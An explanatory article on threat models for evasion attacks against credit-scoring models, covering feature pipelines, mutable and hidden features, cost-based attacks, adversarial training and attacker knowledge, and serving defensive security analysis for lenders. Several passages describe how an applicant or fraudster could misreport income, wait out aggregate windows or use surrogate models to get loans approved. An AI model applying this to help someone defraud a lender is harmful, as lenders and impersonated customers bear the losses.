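# Threat models for credit scoring and other tabular machine learning with hidden engineered features

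## From a loan application to the model's input

Credit scoring uses records about a person or firm to estimate how likely they are to repay a loan. Lenders long relied on expert judgement and hand-built scorecards, but many now train a machine-learning model on past loans with known outcomes and use it to sort new applications. The data are tabular, with a row for each application and a column for each feature, such as monthly income or the number of missed payments. Because an approval is worth money, a lender has to expect that some applicants will choose the numbers they submit to influence the model. How far they succeed depends on how much happens to those numbers before they reach the model, which in lending is a good deal.

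### The path of an application

Fair4All Finance's *RM04 Credit Risk Lending Policy* (2024), a guide for British credit unions and community lenders, describes the usual order of work. The lender first verifies the customer's identity and screens for fraud, then assesses credit risk, and finally checks whether the customer can afford the repayments. No law requires this order, but it saves the effort of scoring people whose identity cannot be verified. Affordability comes last because it involves the most questions, and customers resent a long talk about their spending if the lender then refuses them on credit risk.

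The credit-risk step starts from raw inputs, the values as they enter the lender's system. These come from the applicant's own answers, a credit bureau, and bank accounts. Desktop Underwriter (DU) is the automated underwriting system of Fannie Mae, the American company that buys home loans from lenders. According to Fannie Mae's *Risk Factors Evaluated by DU* (2025), DU considers late payments, use of credit cards, public records such as bankruptcies, and inquiries by other lenders, all taken from the credit report. Other factors include the loan's purpose and term, the borrower's savings, and the debt-to-income ratio. For certain loans, DU can also assess twelve months of bank data.

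Few of these reach a model in their original form. Software called the feature pipeline first computes engineered features from them. The borrower handles little of this work for the debt-to-income ratio. According to Fannie Mae's instructions to lenders, DU copies any open account on the credit report into the application if nobody entered it by hand, and then calculates the ratio itself. A borrower who leaves out a car loan therefore gains nothing if the bureau has it on file. DU also counts credit inquiries, but it does not count inquiries from different mortgage lenders within the same period separately, since they usually mean that the borrower was comparing rates. A feature like this, computed over more than one record, is called an aggregate feature.

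The formulas for these features also change. Fannie Mae (2024) announced that DU version 12.0 would drop certain components from the debt-to-income factor, and that from 2025 it might revise the risk assessment up to four times a year, compared with an average of one or two before.

A bank's own system can be even more opaque. *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2020) describes how BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg, handled overdrafts. When a payment exceeded the customer's balance, the payment engine sent an approval request to a scoring system. That system pulled information from a dozen sources, consolidated the customer's history and turned the request into a vector of 46 features. A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees (here 500), then classified the vector. It was right 80% of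 the time on test data. Ghamizi and colleagues had worked with the bank on the real system, but a non-disclosure agreement kept them from publishing what the 46 features were.

The lender needs a threshold to turn the model's score into a decision. The guide from Fair4All Finance derives one from profit. A loan is commonly called bad if it falls three months or more into arrears within the first year. If a good loan earns £100 on average and a bad one loses £400, the lender breaks even when 100(1 − p) = 400p, where p is the share of bad loans in a group. This gives p = 20%, and the lender should decline groups above that. BGL BNP Paribas instead chose the threshold that maximised the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. Lenders often apply fixed rules alongside the score. In the guide's illustration, customers with a recent court judgment of more than £1,000 turned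 out bad 23% of the time, so the lender refuses all of them, whatever their score.

Some applications reach a human reviewer after the model has made its decision. Fair4All Finance estimates that a lender granting several hundred loans a month, with some years of data, could automate perhaps 90% or more of its decisions, but must keep staff to review appeals. At BGL BNP Paribas, an employee re-examined the requests that the model rejected and could overrule it. The bank did not check the model's approvals this way, and looked at them again only to see whether the customer had repaid. Under this arrangement, an employee reviews an attacker's application only if the attack fails.

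### Evasion attacks and threat models

An evasion attack alters the input to a trained model so that the model gives a wrong decision. It leaves the model itself alone, unlike a poisoning attack, which corrupts the training process. The usual formal definition comes from work on images, and Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a systematic review of 53 studies, restate it. Take a classifier f and an input x whose true label is y. An adversarial example is an altered input x′ that satisfies two conditions:

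‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

The first condition keeps the alteration small by limiting the distance between the two inputs to a budget ε. The second requires that the model now gets the answer wrong. The definition uses only one space, the one containing x, and lets the attacker change x in any direction within it. The formula is the same whether that space contains the applicant's answers or the pipeline's output, but the difference matters a great deal to an applicant.

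A threat model specifies what the formula leaves open, namely the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the American standards institute NIST, sorts goals into three groups: disrupting a service, making it produce wrong outputs, and extracting confidential information. Evasion belongs to the second group. In lending the goal is narrower, because hardly anyone wants to turn an approval into a refusal. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, built this into several of their attacks, which pushed loans that had ended in default towards the class of loans repaid in full.

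A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the training data and the model's design. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing and may at most submit inputs and observe the outputs; each submission is a query. A grey-box attacker's knowledge falls between these extremes. A common grey-box assumption is that the attacker knows the feature representation, meaning which features the model receives and how the pipeline forms them. Vassilev and colleagues single out this assumption as important in finance, healthcare and cybersecurity, where software extracts features before passing them to a model. Researchers can easily grant an attacker this knowledge without noticing, by running the attack on a table of finished features.

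This literature uses "capability" in two senses. Dyrmishi and colleagues use it for the methods an attacker has for constructing adversarial examples, such as following the model's gradients. The NIST taxonomy uses it for what the attacker controls, such as the data submitted to a deployed model, the training data or the source code. The second sense is the useful one for a loan applicant, who can easily obtain a clever algorithm but is limited by how many of the model's inputs they can change.

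### Pixels and columns

In the standard experiment on images, the attacker can see and change every pixel. Each pixel is a number between 0 and 255, and if the changes are small, the result is still a valid picture of the same thing. The attacker edits essentially the same input that the model classifies.

Part of a row in a lender's table is out of an attacker's reach, and its features are also not interchangeable like pixels. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019) made the second point in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, one of the first papers on the subject. An expert who reads a loan application will look closely at the income and barely at the number of pets. The paper therefore proposed weighting each change by the importance an expert would attach to that feature, so that a large change in a trivial column could count as less visible than a small change in a central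 one. This assumes that an expert reads the application, but in the Luxembourg bank's process described above, nobody would have read the ones that succeeded.

Columns also depend on each other. For example, total debt must equal the sum of the individual debts. Each categorical column must also contain a category that exists. Rules like these, which every genuine record satisfies, are called domain constraints. Attacks designed for images tend to break these constraints when applied to tables, and a routine data check can easily catch the resulting records.

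Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) point out in *Tabular Bench*, a benchmark for attacks on tabular models, that feature engineering in such systems is often "secret" and inaccessible to the attacker. In credit scoring, the user can alter some of the model's features, while the others result from internal processing that adds the lender's domain knowledge before the data reach the model. The attacker may not know that these other features exist or how the features relate to one another. If a monitoring system detects a violated relation, it quarantines the input and the attacker receives a rejection. Simonetto et al. conclude that the field needs new threat models that account for this.

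TabularBench models the applicant's limited control over the features but not the applicant's limited knowledge. Its credit task uses loan data published by Lending Club, an American online lender, and treats the 19 features under the lender's control as immutable, so no attack may change them. But the benchmark's attack follows the model's gradients and has the domain constraints written into its objective, so the simulated attacker is far better informed than the applicant Simonetto and colleagues describe. This is a sensible choice for a worst case, but the resulting figures don't measure what an outsider with a web form could do.

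Freezing some columns also leaves open which of the others an applicant can change. Niewzwaag and colleagues, also working with Lending Club data, attacked only features that an applicant could "plausibly manipulate". They list annual income and the debt-to-income ratio as separate features. In a system like Fannie Mae's, applicants don't enter the ratio. The lender's software calculates it, and it changes when the stated income changes. The applicant works in the input space, the set of possible raw inputs. An attack that sets income and the ratio independently works in the feature space, the set of vectors the pipeline can produce for the model, and sometimes, as here, outside it.

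### A small invented case

A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates the distinction. An applicant asks a lender for 12,000 over 24 months, so the monthly instalment is 500, ignoring interest. The applicant earns 3,000 a month and already pays 700 a month on other debts. The lender's pipeline computes three engineered features from these facts and the lender's own records, and the model adds them up with fixed weights.

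| Feature | Calculation | Value | Weight | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r, repayments relative to income | (700 + 500) / 3,000 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.80 |
| v, applications in the last 90 days | count of records | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| a, loan relative to the peer median | 12,000 / 10,000 | 1.2 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Risk | 2r + 0.1v + 0.25a | | | 1.20 |

The lender approves applications with a risk score below 1.15, so it refuses this one. The score rises with the risk of default, but it is not a probability.

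The applicant sees the amount, term and income on the form, and the refusal, but not v, a or the formula. Anyone who guesses that the lender uses the ratio r can calculate it. The features v and a are hidden, for somewhat different reasons. For v, the applicant may remember applying for credit last month but not suspect that the lender counts recent applications. For a, the peer median of 10,000 comes from other people's loans, so the applicant cannot find it in their own records. The amount feeds two features.

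### Honest adjustment, false statements and third parties

Suppose that the applicant asks for 36 months instead of 24. The instalment falls, and r falls with it. This is a legitimate adjustment, since lenders offer a choice of terms so that borrowers can pick one they can afford. The longer term may still count against the applicant, as DU treats a longer mortgage term as a risk factor of its own. Now suppose that the applicant keeps the 24 months and writes 3,600 in the income box while still earning 3,000. This is misreporting, and Ballet and colleagues opened their paper with this scenario. In most legal systems, knowingly making a false statement to obtain credit can amount to fraud.

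Ghamizi and colleagues considered a different threat at BGL BNP Paribas, in which a malicious third party could modify the requested credit and the customer's profile so that the system would accept overdrafts it should reject. The customer named in the request may know nothing about it and may be the victim. Such an attacker could also reach records that no applicant can edit, which makes both the attacker's capability and the wrong greater.

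The formal definition helps separate the honest case from the other two because it requires the model's answer to differ from the true label y. A lie about income doesn't change the borrower's finances, so a loan that was a bad risk remains one, and approving it is a mistake by the lender's own standard. A longer term changes the loan itself and may actually make the borrower more likely to repay, in which case the approval is correct and no evasion has taken place. Dyrmishi and colleagues make the same point with a change of employment status from "employed" to "unemployed". It alters only one column, but the applicant is now a higher risk, so a rejection would be correct.

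None of this is visible in the altered row. The features that Niewzwaag and colleagues let their attacker change include the applicant's zip code. The model receives the same new value whether an applicant moves house, an applicant lies about where they live, or a thief substitutes their own address. That is a reason to use one threat model for all three cases when the question is which inputs would flip a decision, but the cases still call for different responses. Checking payslips helps against false incomes but not against a stolen account, and the lender needs no defence against a borrower who asks for a longer term. An experiment that counts every flipped refusal as a successful attack will include some decisions that the lender would have been glad to make.

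## Which inputs an applicant can change

Income, loan term and zip code are all inputs to the model, but an applicant has more control over some than others. A controllable feature is one the applicant sets directly, like the requested amount when the pipeline passes it on unchanged. A derived feature changes when the applicant changes something else, and a fixed feature is one the applicant cannot change. In the previous section's invented example, the ratio r is a derived feature because it depends on the amount, the term and the income. The feature a is also derived because it compares the amount with the peer median, though the applicant cannot change the median itself. The count v of recent applications is fixed on the day of the application.

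To place a feature in one of these classes, a lender has to know who supplies the raw inputs behind it, whether anyone checks them, and how much money, time and legal risk changing them would involve. The table gives typical answers for consumer lending, though lenders differ.

| Raw input | Supplied by | Usual check | Cost of a change | Class on the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested amount | Applicant | None needed | Free, but the loan is a different size | Controllable |
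| Term | Applicant | None needed | Free to choose; a longer term usually means more interest | Controllable |
| Income | Applicant, sometimes bank data | Payslips or account data | Months for a real rise; legal risk for a false figure | Controllable if unchecked |
| Employment | Applicant | Payslips or employer | Weeks or months for a new job; legal risk for a false claim | Controllable if unchecked |
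| Device data | Applicant's phone or computer | Varies | Little money or time | Mostly controllable |
| Repayment history | Credit bureau or lender | Lender receives it directly | Months or years of payments | Fixed |
| Age | Applicant or identity document | Identity check | No real change possible; legal risk for a false date | Fixed if checked |
| Risk grade | Lender | Internal | No direct route | Fixed |

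Applicants can change their recorded age if they supply it themselves, although researchers usually give age as their first example of a feature that nobody can change. Almeida, writing on the engineering blog of the digital bank Nubank, describes a health insurer that gives financial benefits to people whom a model rates as being at high risk of heart disease. In his example, the risk climbs steeply from an age of about 54, so if customers report their own age, some will eventually learn to overstate it. Almeida adds that which features users can change depends entirely on how engineers built the system, so modellers may have to ask the engineers which sources feed each feature.

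Checking payslips prevents much misreporting of income, but applicants can still change this input through a real pay rise, which is what a lender would want.

### The split at BGL BNP Paribas

Ghamizi and colleagues treated 16 of the 46 features in the bank's overdraft-approval model as mutable and the other 30 as immutable. The immutable features included the risk grade that the bank assigns to each customer and every feature that aggregates data over time. Outsiders can't check the split column by column because of the non-disclosure agreement. The immutable features strongly affected the attack, since the same request may succeed for one customer and fail for another. Ghamizi et al. therefore treated each customer as a separate starting point.

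The split is sensible for a single overdraft request, because the system answers in real time and a customer cannot change six months of account history while a payment waits for approval. It is much less convincing over a longer period.

Research on recourse also considers changes that take time. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering inputs they can act on. One of their experiments used the records of 30,000 credit-card customers, with 16 features for each. One feature counted how many of the last six months had low spending, an aggregate of the kind that the Luxembourg study held fixed. Ustun and his co-authors let it take any whole value from 0 to 6. The changes they computed for one refused customer included lowering it from 6 to 5, which takes about a month of higher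 spending.

The invented applicant can do something similar with v. Suppose the lender also records the refused application. A second application the next day is then scored with v = 2, and the score rises from 1.20 to 1.30. If the applicant instead waits 90 days without applying, both records drop out of the window, v falls to 0, and the score falls to 1.10, which is below the threshold of 1.15. This assumes that nothing else changes, including the peer median. Waiting requires no false statement or knowledge of the formula.

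How long an aggregate stays fixed depends on its window. Ustun and colleagues found that some of the credit-card customers had no way to obtain approval. They traced this to an indicator of whether the person had *ever* defaulted on a loan, which never returns to zero after a default. They suggested replacing it with an indicator of whether the person had *recently* defaulted, which returns to zero once enough time has passed. The choice matters both to an honest borrower who wants a second chance and to a fraudster who can wait.

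Customers can't set the bank's risk grade themselves, but what they say in their next interview may influence it. In Ghamizi and colleagues' example, the grade is a whole number from 1 to 10 that reflects the customer's profile and past interviews with the bank.

Recent work still often ignores how features can change over time. *ElliCE* (2026), a method for finding changes that would reverse a refusal, lists historical records alongside demographic characteristics as features that nobody can modify. Existing records are fixed, but a feature that summarises the most recent ones changes as new records are added, so a threat model needs to state how long the attacker can wait. A thief using a stolen account may have only hours before the owner notices, while someone who borrows in their own name and never intends to repay can spend a year building up a good record first.

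### Mutable and actionable features

Evasion and recourse are nearly the same problem mathematically. In both, someone with features x looks for a change a, from a set A(x) of feasible changes, such that the model approves x + a. Ustun and colleagues look for the cheapest such change:

minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x).

Most of the judgement goes into defining the set A(x). A feature is mutable if its value can change, and actionable if a person could reasonably act to change it. Some features, such as age, are immutable. Others can change in only one direction, since a person can gain a doctorate but not lose it. Marital status can change both ways, but Ustun et al. note that a model's designers should not count it as actionable. A lender could not reasonably advise an applicant to get divorced.

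An attacker has no reason to respect the second restriction. The attacker can change anything that is mutable and within their means, including marital status, and can give false answers that no lender would recommend. Recourse software comes with ready-made lists of actionable features, and a security tester who borrows one will underestimate the attacker. The lists can also be too permissive. For a second dataset, Ustun and colleagues treated every feature except age and number of dependents as actionable. The changes they computed for a 28-year-old included going from no payments 60 to 89 days late to one, which satisfies the model but is poor advice.

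Limits on each feature matter just as much. Ustun and colleagues show that if features have no bounds, a linear classifier with at least one actionable feature gives everyone recourse. An applicant could raise their income as far as necessary, perhaps from $50,000 to $1 million. If all features have bounds, a single immutable feature can leave some people without recourse. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) extends both results to newer models that classify a row by comparing it with labelled examples supplied at the same time. Attack experiments need limits too, because nearly every refusal can look reversible if stated income has no ceiling.

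Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, go a step further and list every point that a person can get to. They call this the reachable set:

R(x) = {x + a : a ∈ A(x)}.

The first example is an invented set of 150 borrowers with two yes-or-no features, whether the person has applied before and whether they are 60 or older. Both can change only from no to yes. The most accurate classifier refuses the 42 people for whom both answers are yes, including 15 who repaid, and none of them can change either answer.

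The method that Kothari et al. describe lists every feasible change by repeatedly finding the smallest one not yet on the list, until none remain. It then runs the model on the result of each change. If every decision is a refusal, the person provably has no recourse. An ordinary search or attack that finds nothing can't prove this, because it may have missed a feasible change. The proof requires a complete list, and their way of building one works for features with discrete values.

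Kothari and colleagues also handle derived features explicitly. If someone's account history grows from zero to two years, their age must also rise by two years, although age is not itself actionable. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) makes the general point that people change their features through actions, and one action may affect several features. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) notes that what is actionable varies from person to person, and that features which are actionable one by one may not be attainable together. For example, someone could finish a degree or double their working hours, but perhaps not both in the same six months.

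A lender can run the same procedure twice with different sets of changes. In the first run, A(x) contains honest improvements, and if a person has no route to approval, the model may be shutting people out. In the second, A(x) contains only manipulations, and any route to approval is a weakness. Kothari and colleagues say the second set "encodes a threat model". Ustun and colleagues propose a related comparison between features that bear on repayment, such as income, and features that are easy to manipulate, such as social media presence. If approval becomes much easier once the second kind is allowed, the model is rewarding manipulation.

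### Why distance misleads

Both kinds of search need a measure of how hard a change is. The standard definition of an adversarial example uses the distance between the old and new feature vectors, which Ghamizi and colleagues call a good first indication of the effort required. *PermuteAttack* (Hashemi and Fathi, 2020), an attack on credit scorecards, limits both the number of changed features and the Euclidean distance. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) still measures a recommendation by the sum of the absolute changes and the number of features changed.

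Any one of three changes would bring the invented applicant's score below the threshold. Extending the term from 24 to 36 months changes that input by 12 and costs some extra interest. Falsely reporting a monthly income of 3,600 instead of 3,000 changes the input by 600 and exposes the applicant to a fraud charge. Waiting for the application count to fall from one to zero changes it by 1 and takes three months. The sizes of the changes don't measure these consequences, and the 600 would become 7,200 if the form asked for annual income. Counting the changed inputs doesn't help either, because each option changes only one.

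Researchers can remove the dependence on units by measuring changes in percentiles of the population. On the scale that Ustun and colleagues use, a difficulty of 0.25 means that the person must move some feature past at least a quarter of other people. They also offer a logarithmic version in which progress gets harder near the top. Moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income scores about 0.69 on that version, and moving from the 50th to the 55th scores about 0.11. By default, a percentile of income counts the same as a percentile of any other feature. Ustun and colleagues suggest that an expert adjust the relative difficulty of each feature.

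Distance is also a poor guide to whether anyone will notice a change. Ballet and colleagues compared their attack, which avoids the features an expert would examine, with DeepFool, an attack designed for images. Across four financial datasets, their changes were on average 1.7 times as large as DeepFool's in plain distance, but smaller once each feature was weighted by its presumed importance to the expert. For categories, distance hardly makes sense. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, ask whether a switch from an Android phone to an iPhone is imperceptible. The question has no good answer, and they propose measuring what the switch costs the attacker instead.

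### Cost and utility

Kireev and colleagues replace the distance with a cost function c(x, x′), the price of turning x into x′. An attacker with a budget ε looks for any x′ that reverses the decision and satisfies

c(x, x′) ≤ ε.

Unlike a distance, the cost of changing a value can be in dollars and can differ between raising and lowering it. The total cost is the sum over the individual changes.

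A fixed budget still treats every target alike, although nobody would spend $5,000 to obtain a $1,000 loan. Kireev et al. therefore add a gain g, what the attacker receives if the attack works, and define the utility as the gain minus the cost. An attacker who wants a profit of at least τ accepts only changes for which

g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ.

If the gain is held constant, this gives each application its own budget of g − τ, so the attacker can spend more on a large loan than on a small one. The formula can also include legal risk as an expected loss that reduces the gain.

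Kireev and colleagues used the records of about 300,000 home-loan applicants from the lender Home Credit. They assigned costs to six groups of features based on hypothetical scenarios.

| Group | Assumed cost of a change |
|---|---|
| Incidental details, such as the weekday of the application | $0.10 |
| Income | $1 for each extra $1 |
| Telephone details | $10 |
| Official records that can change temporarily, such as car ownership | $100 |
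| Changes that need forged documents or a lasting change of status, such as education | $1,000 |
| Scores from outside credit agencies | $10,000 per step |

Each step in the last row halves the gap between the applicant's score and the maximum. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 therefore costs as much as going from 0.9 to 0.95. Kireev and colleagues admit that this is not fully realistic, since only the agencies know exactly how they calculate their scores.

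On these assumptions an attacker can modify 28 of the 33 features, compared with 16 of 46 at the Luxembourg bank. Much of the difference comes from the method. Ghamizi and colleagues had to classify each feature as modifiable or fixed, whereas a cost function can make an outside credit score modifiable but expensive. This is closer to how fraud works, but the count depends on the prices assigned. In the income row, each extra dollar of income costs the applicant one dollar. Kireev and colleagues chose that price partly to show how the method handles numbers. It may be reasonable for an applicant who must produce real money, but entering a higher figure on a form that nobody checks costs nothing.

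Adding up costs by feature can also count the cost of a single action several times. Six of the Home Credit features are flags that compare the regions and cities of the applicant's registered, home and work addresses. Each costs $100 to change, but a single new home address can alter four of them, which would bring the total under the formula to $400. Kireev and colleagues say that they avoided features with mutual dependencies and treated the rest as independent, but these flags suggest that they didn't avoid all of them. If the cost were attached to the raw input instead, the change of address would be counted once.

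Kireev and colleagues first attacked models that had no defence, assuming an attacker who could query the model freely and see its score. On the home-loan data, a successful attack yielded an average utility of between $400,000 and $600,000. These figures mostly reflect the size of the loans, because the gain is counted as the whole amount of credit. That fits an applicant who will never repay, but one who intends to repay gains much less, perhaps the difference between this loan and the next best offer. The study also doesn't require that the applicant's true risk stay the same, so an honest change that made the loan safer would count as an attack. It holds the gain constant, so the attacker cannot change the requested amount, which is one of the easiest inputs for a real applicant to change. In the Luxembourg study, by contrast, the attack was designed to push the amount up, and its search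 gave this goal 100 times the weight of keeping the distance small.

Kireev and colleagues' main result concerns defence by adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked examples with their correct labels. Training the home-loan model against an attacker with a fixed budget gave it little protection against one who sought profit, and with a training budget of $4,000 the profit-seeker's utility even rose. Training against the profit-seeker helped against both. In its loosest setting, which considered only attackers who wanted a profit of at least $1 million, this training cut the attackers' success rate by 40% without reducing accuracy, probably because it concentrates on large loans, where an attacker can afford to change the most.

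A lender who doesn't know the attacker's aims should therefore prepare for one who weighs costs against gains. But the lender has to estimate both, which Kireev and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work. In principle, a lower bound on the costs is enough, because a model that withstands an attack will still withstand it if it costs more than estimated. If the lender overestimates the costs, the protection may fail.

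### What checks can do

The simplest defence is to remove every feature that an attacker can change. Kireev and colleagues tried this as a baseline. On the home-loan data it made the model immune to their attacks, but accuracy fell from 68.0% to 55.6%. Random guessing gives about 50%, so most of the model's accuracy above chance came from features that an applicant could influence. This is unsurprising in lending, since income and debts are informative and people can change them.

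Checking an input keeps the information and makes a false value harder to pass off. Almeida suggests replacing self-reported values with somewhat older data from a trusted source. This works well against misreporting, but it also delays the benefit of a real pay rise. Another suggestion is to use coarser values, such as income bands. Small changes within a band then have no effect, but an applicant just below a boundary can still move up a band with a small lie. He also mentions limiting a feature to a valid range, which stops absurd values but not plausible false ones.

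Document checks are reliable only if the documents are genuine. The $1,000 cost that Kireev and colleagues assumed for this group was an illustrative figure from 2022, and generative AI may have made convincing forgeries cheaper since then. A lender that gets the same facts directly from a bureau or a bank depends less on forgery being expensive.

A check on one input can also lead an attacker to change another instead, as in the attack by Ballet and colleagues. Almeida recommends that a lender find out which features influence the model most, in which direction, and which of them users can easily exploit. In the invented case, the lender should start with the stated income, because overstating it by a fifth lowers the score more than either the longer term or the three-month wait does, and takes no time if nobody checks.

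## What an attacker may know about hidden features

The income an applicant must state to be approved depends on features they may not know. In the invented case, the risk score is 2r + 0.1v + 0.25a, and the lender approves scores below 1.15. Suppose a fraudster applying in the applicant's name has this formula, the peer median, and the applicant's real income and debts, but doesn't know v, the number of applications in the last 90 days. If v is 1, any stated income above 3,200 a month is enough for approval. If v is 2, approval requires almost 3,700, and if v is 4, more than 5,300. The lender may refuse the application if the stated income is too low, or ask for payslips if it is high.

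This fraudster, who knows the formula but not every value, falls between white-box and black-box, in a grey-box category that includes almost every other attacker. The labels also mean different things in different papers. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) compared two earlier studies that both assumed a black-box attacker. In one study, the attacker knew every feature the model received. In the other, the attacker had only the raw data, before any software had extracted features from it. At a lender, the first attacker would know about v and a, while the second would know only the application form.

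*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attacks on tabular models, defines the three labels by the attacker's access to the model's architecture, parameters and training data. The definitions leave out the feature pipeline, although one of the paper's examples of tabular data is a bank loan application. The benchmark tests only white-box attacks, which give an upper bound on a model's vulnerability. The omission matters little in these tests, because an attacker who edits the finished table with full access to the model does not need the pipeline, but it does matter when assessing what an outsider could do.

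### Six kinds of knowledge

A lender's threat model can replace the three labels with six questions. The table applies all of them to v.

| The attacker may know | Example |
|---|---|
| That the feature exists | The lender counts recent applications for credit |
| Its formula | The count covers 90 days and includes refused applications |
| Its current value | This applicant's count is 1 today |
| The constraints that link it to other features | The 90-day count cannot exceed the 12-month count |
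| The model's weights | Each application adds 0.1 to the risk score |
| The training data | The past loans from which the lender estimated that 0.1 |

This scheme groups the kind of model, such as a random forest, with the weights, although an attacker can know the kind of model without knowing the weights. For example, outsiders know that BGL BNP Paribas used a random forest but can only guess at most of its features.

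A formula can be public while the value stays unknown. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (2023) describes the feature pipeline as a function f that takes all N rows of the raw table, X, and returns the engineered features for a given row:

x′ = f(X).

An applicant who knows f but has only their own row can calculate r but not a, which also depends on the peer median. Even if the lender published the definition of a, the applicant would not know that their own value is 1.2.

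A lender's model may use a credit score from an outside agency as a feature. Borrowers in many countries can look up their own score, but not the agency's formula. A borrower may therefore know the exact value of this feature but have no way to predict what it will be after they close a credit card.

Constraints are easier to know than formulas. Every formula implies a constraint, since a recorded ratio must equal its numerator over its denominator, but an attacker can know a constraint without knowing any formula. For example, a 90-day count cannot exceed the 12-month count of the same events, whatever exactly the lender counts. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) calls awareness of such relations domain knowledge, treats it as separate from knowledge of the model and of the training data, and combines the three in ten scenarios. Domain knowledge is most useful to an attacker who edits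 finished feature vectors and must keep them consistent. When an applicant fills in a web form, the lender's software computes consistent engineered features, but the applicant must still keep their answers consistent, for instance a stated salary and a stated job.

An attacker may also know the training data without knowing the model's weights. Lending Club's loans are public, so anyone can train a model on them, but the result is not the model of any particular lender. One scenario in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* is an attacker who uses one bank's public credit-scoring data against another bank. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) lists ways such a surrogate model can differ from its target. It may have training data from a different source, a different architecture, or a different class balance, meaning the share of each outcome in the training data. The experiments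 used photographs, such as cats and dogs collected from two search engines, so the size of the measured losses is little guide to what would happen with loans. Class balance is still relevant to loans, because defaults are usually a small share of them and a lender may train on a sample that contains more. An attacker who trains on the natural proportions then gets a different model, even with data from the same source. The paper adds that, without full access, attackers cannot tell in advance how well their surrogate matches the target.

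An attacker may even have the training data without the formulas for its features. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on attacks against card-fraud detection, uses a well-known public table of about 250,000 payments made by European cardholders in September 2013. The table's publishers had applied principal component analysis, which replaces the original columns with mixtures of them. Anyone can download the table and train a model on it, but an outsider without the formulas for the mixtures cannot work out what values a new payment would have in those columns.

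### The tuple and the FAIL model

Researchers began to itemise the attacker's knowledge well before they turned to credit data. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the first decade of research on attacks against machine learning, write it as a tuple of four components:

θ = (D, X, f, w).

Here D is the training data, X the feature set, f the learning algorithm together with the objective it minimises, and w the trained parameters. (These letters are theirs; X and f meant the raw table and the pipeline above.) A hat over a letter means that the attacker has only an estimate or a substitute. This gives four standard cases:

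| Case | What the attacker has |
|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | (D, X, f, w) |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate data | (D̂, X, f, ŵ) |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate learner | (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ) |
| "Zero knowledge" | (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ) |

By convention, the feature set is the last component that threat models treat as unknown to the attacker. An attacker who doesn't know the data, the algorithm or the parameters can still be assumed to know exactly which features the model receives. This order is odd for a lender, because the kind of model is often easier to guess than the features.

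Biggio and Roli also doubt that anyone attacks with zero knowledge. The attacker knows what the system is for and, for an attack to work, must have some idea which changes will affect its features. Their example is a malware detector that watches what a program does when it runs. An attacker who adds code that never executes will not affect this detector and will learn nothing from trying. The same is true of a loan applicant who tidies up social media accounts that the lender never looks at.

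The tuple works well for image recognition, where the features are the pixels and the attacker has the picture. It fits a lender's pipeline less well. The letter X stands for both a feature's existence and its formula, and no letter stands for the feature's current value, because someone who holds the picture can read the values off it. Constraints appear separately, under the attacker's capability, as a limit on the changes an attack may make.

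The FAIL model of Suciu and colleagues comes closer. Its name stands for four dimensions: features, algorithm, instances (the training examples) and leverage. The features dimension is the set of features that the attacker can read, and leverage is the set that the attacker can write:

R = {xᵢ : xᵢ is readable} and W = {xᵢ : xᵢ is writable}.

Since the model scores the two separately, a feature can fall into any of four groups.

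| | The attacker can change it | The attacker cannot change it |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker knows its value | Requested amount | Missed payments shown on the applicant's own credit report |
| The attacker does not know its value | a, the loan relative to the peer median | The bank's internal risk grade |

People tend to forget the lower left group. An applicant who asks for a smaller loan lowers the hidden feature *a* without learning what it is. Suciu and colleagues make the general point that keeping a feature secret does not stop an attacker from changing it indirectly or building a stand-in for it.

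Each dimension also comes with questions for whoever designs an experiment. The questions about features are which ones the defender could keep secret and whether the attacker could access the exact values. The questions about leverage are which features the attacker can modify and what side effects a modification has. These questions are better than the notation, because a feature is either in the set R of readable features or not, which cannot properly represent an applicant who knows that the lender counts applications but not over what period.

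The questions also help in reading other people's work. Suciu and colleagues reviewed earlier attacks and checked whether the description of each stated any limits along each dimension. A well-known attack by Carlini and co-authors required complete knowledge of the model and its parameters, and its description did not discuss knowledge of the features.

They also tested whether the dimensions matter. The attacker built altered images of handwritten digits on a surrogate model and tried them on the real classifier, with 100 attempts for each setting. With full knowledge, 80% succeeded. The researchers then hid the border of each image from the attacker, which removed about a third of the pixels. In that setting, 67% of the attacks worked on the surrogate, but only 3% worked on the real classifier. With over 60% of the pixels hidden, 86% worked on the surrogate and 7% on the real classifier.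 When the researchers instead limited how much of the image the attacker could change, success stayed at 80% with 62% of the image alterable, but fell to 34% at 41% and to 4% at 18%.

These numbers come from images of digits, and a hidden strip of pixels is not much like a hidden count of applications. Hiding features also did not always hinder the attacker. In the same study, a poisoning attack on a colour photograph classifier worked about as well with the outer two thirds of each image hidden as with full knowledge. The gap between apparent and real success is the more useful finding for lenders, because an attacker whose surrogate lacks v will not notice the problem until the lender refuses the applications.

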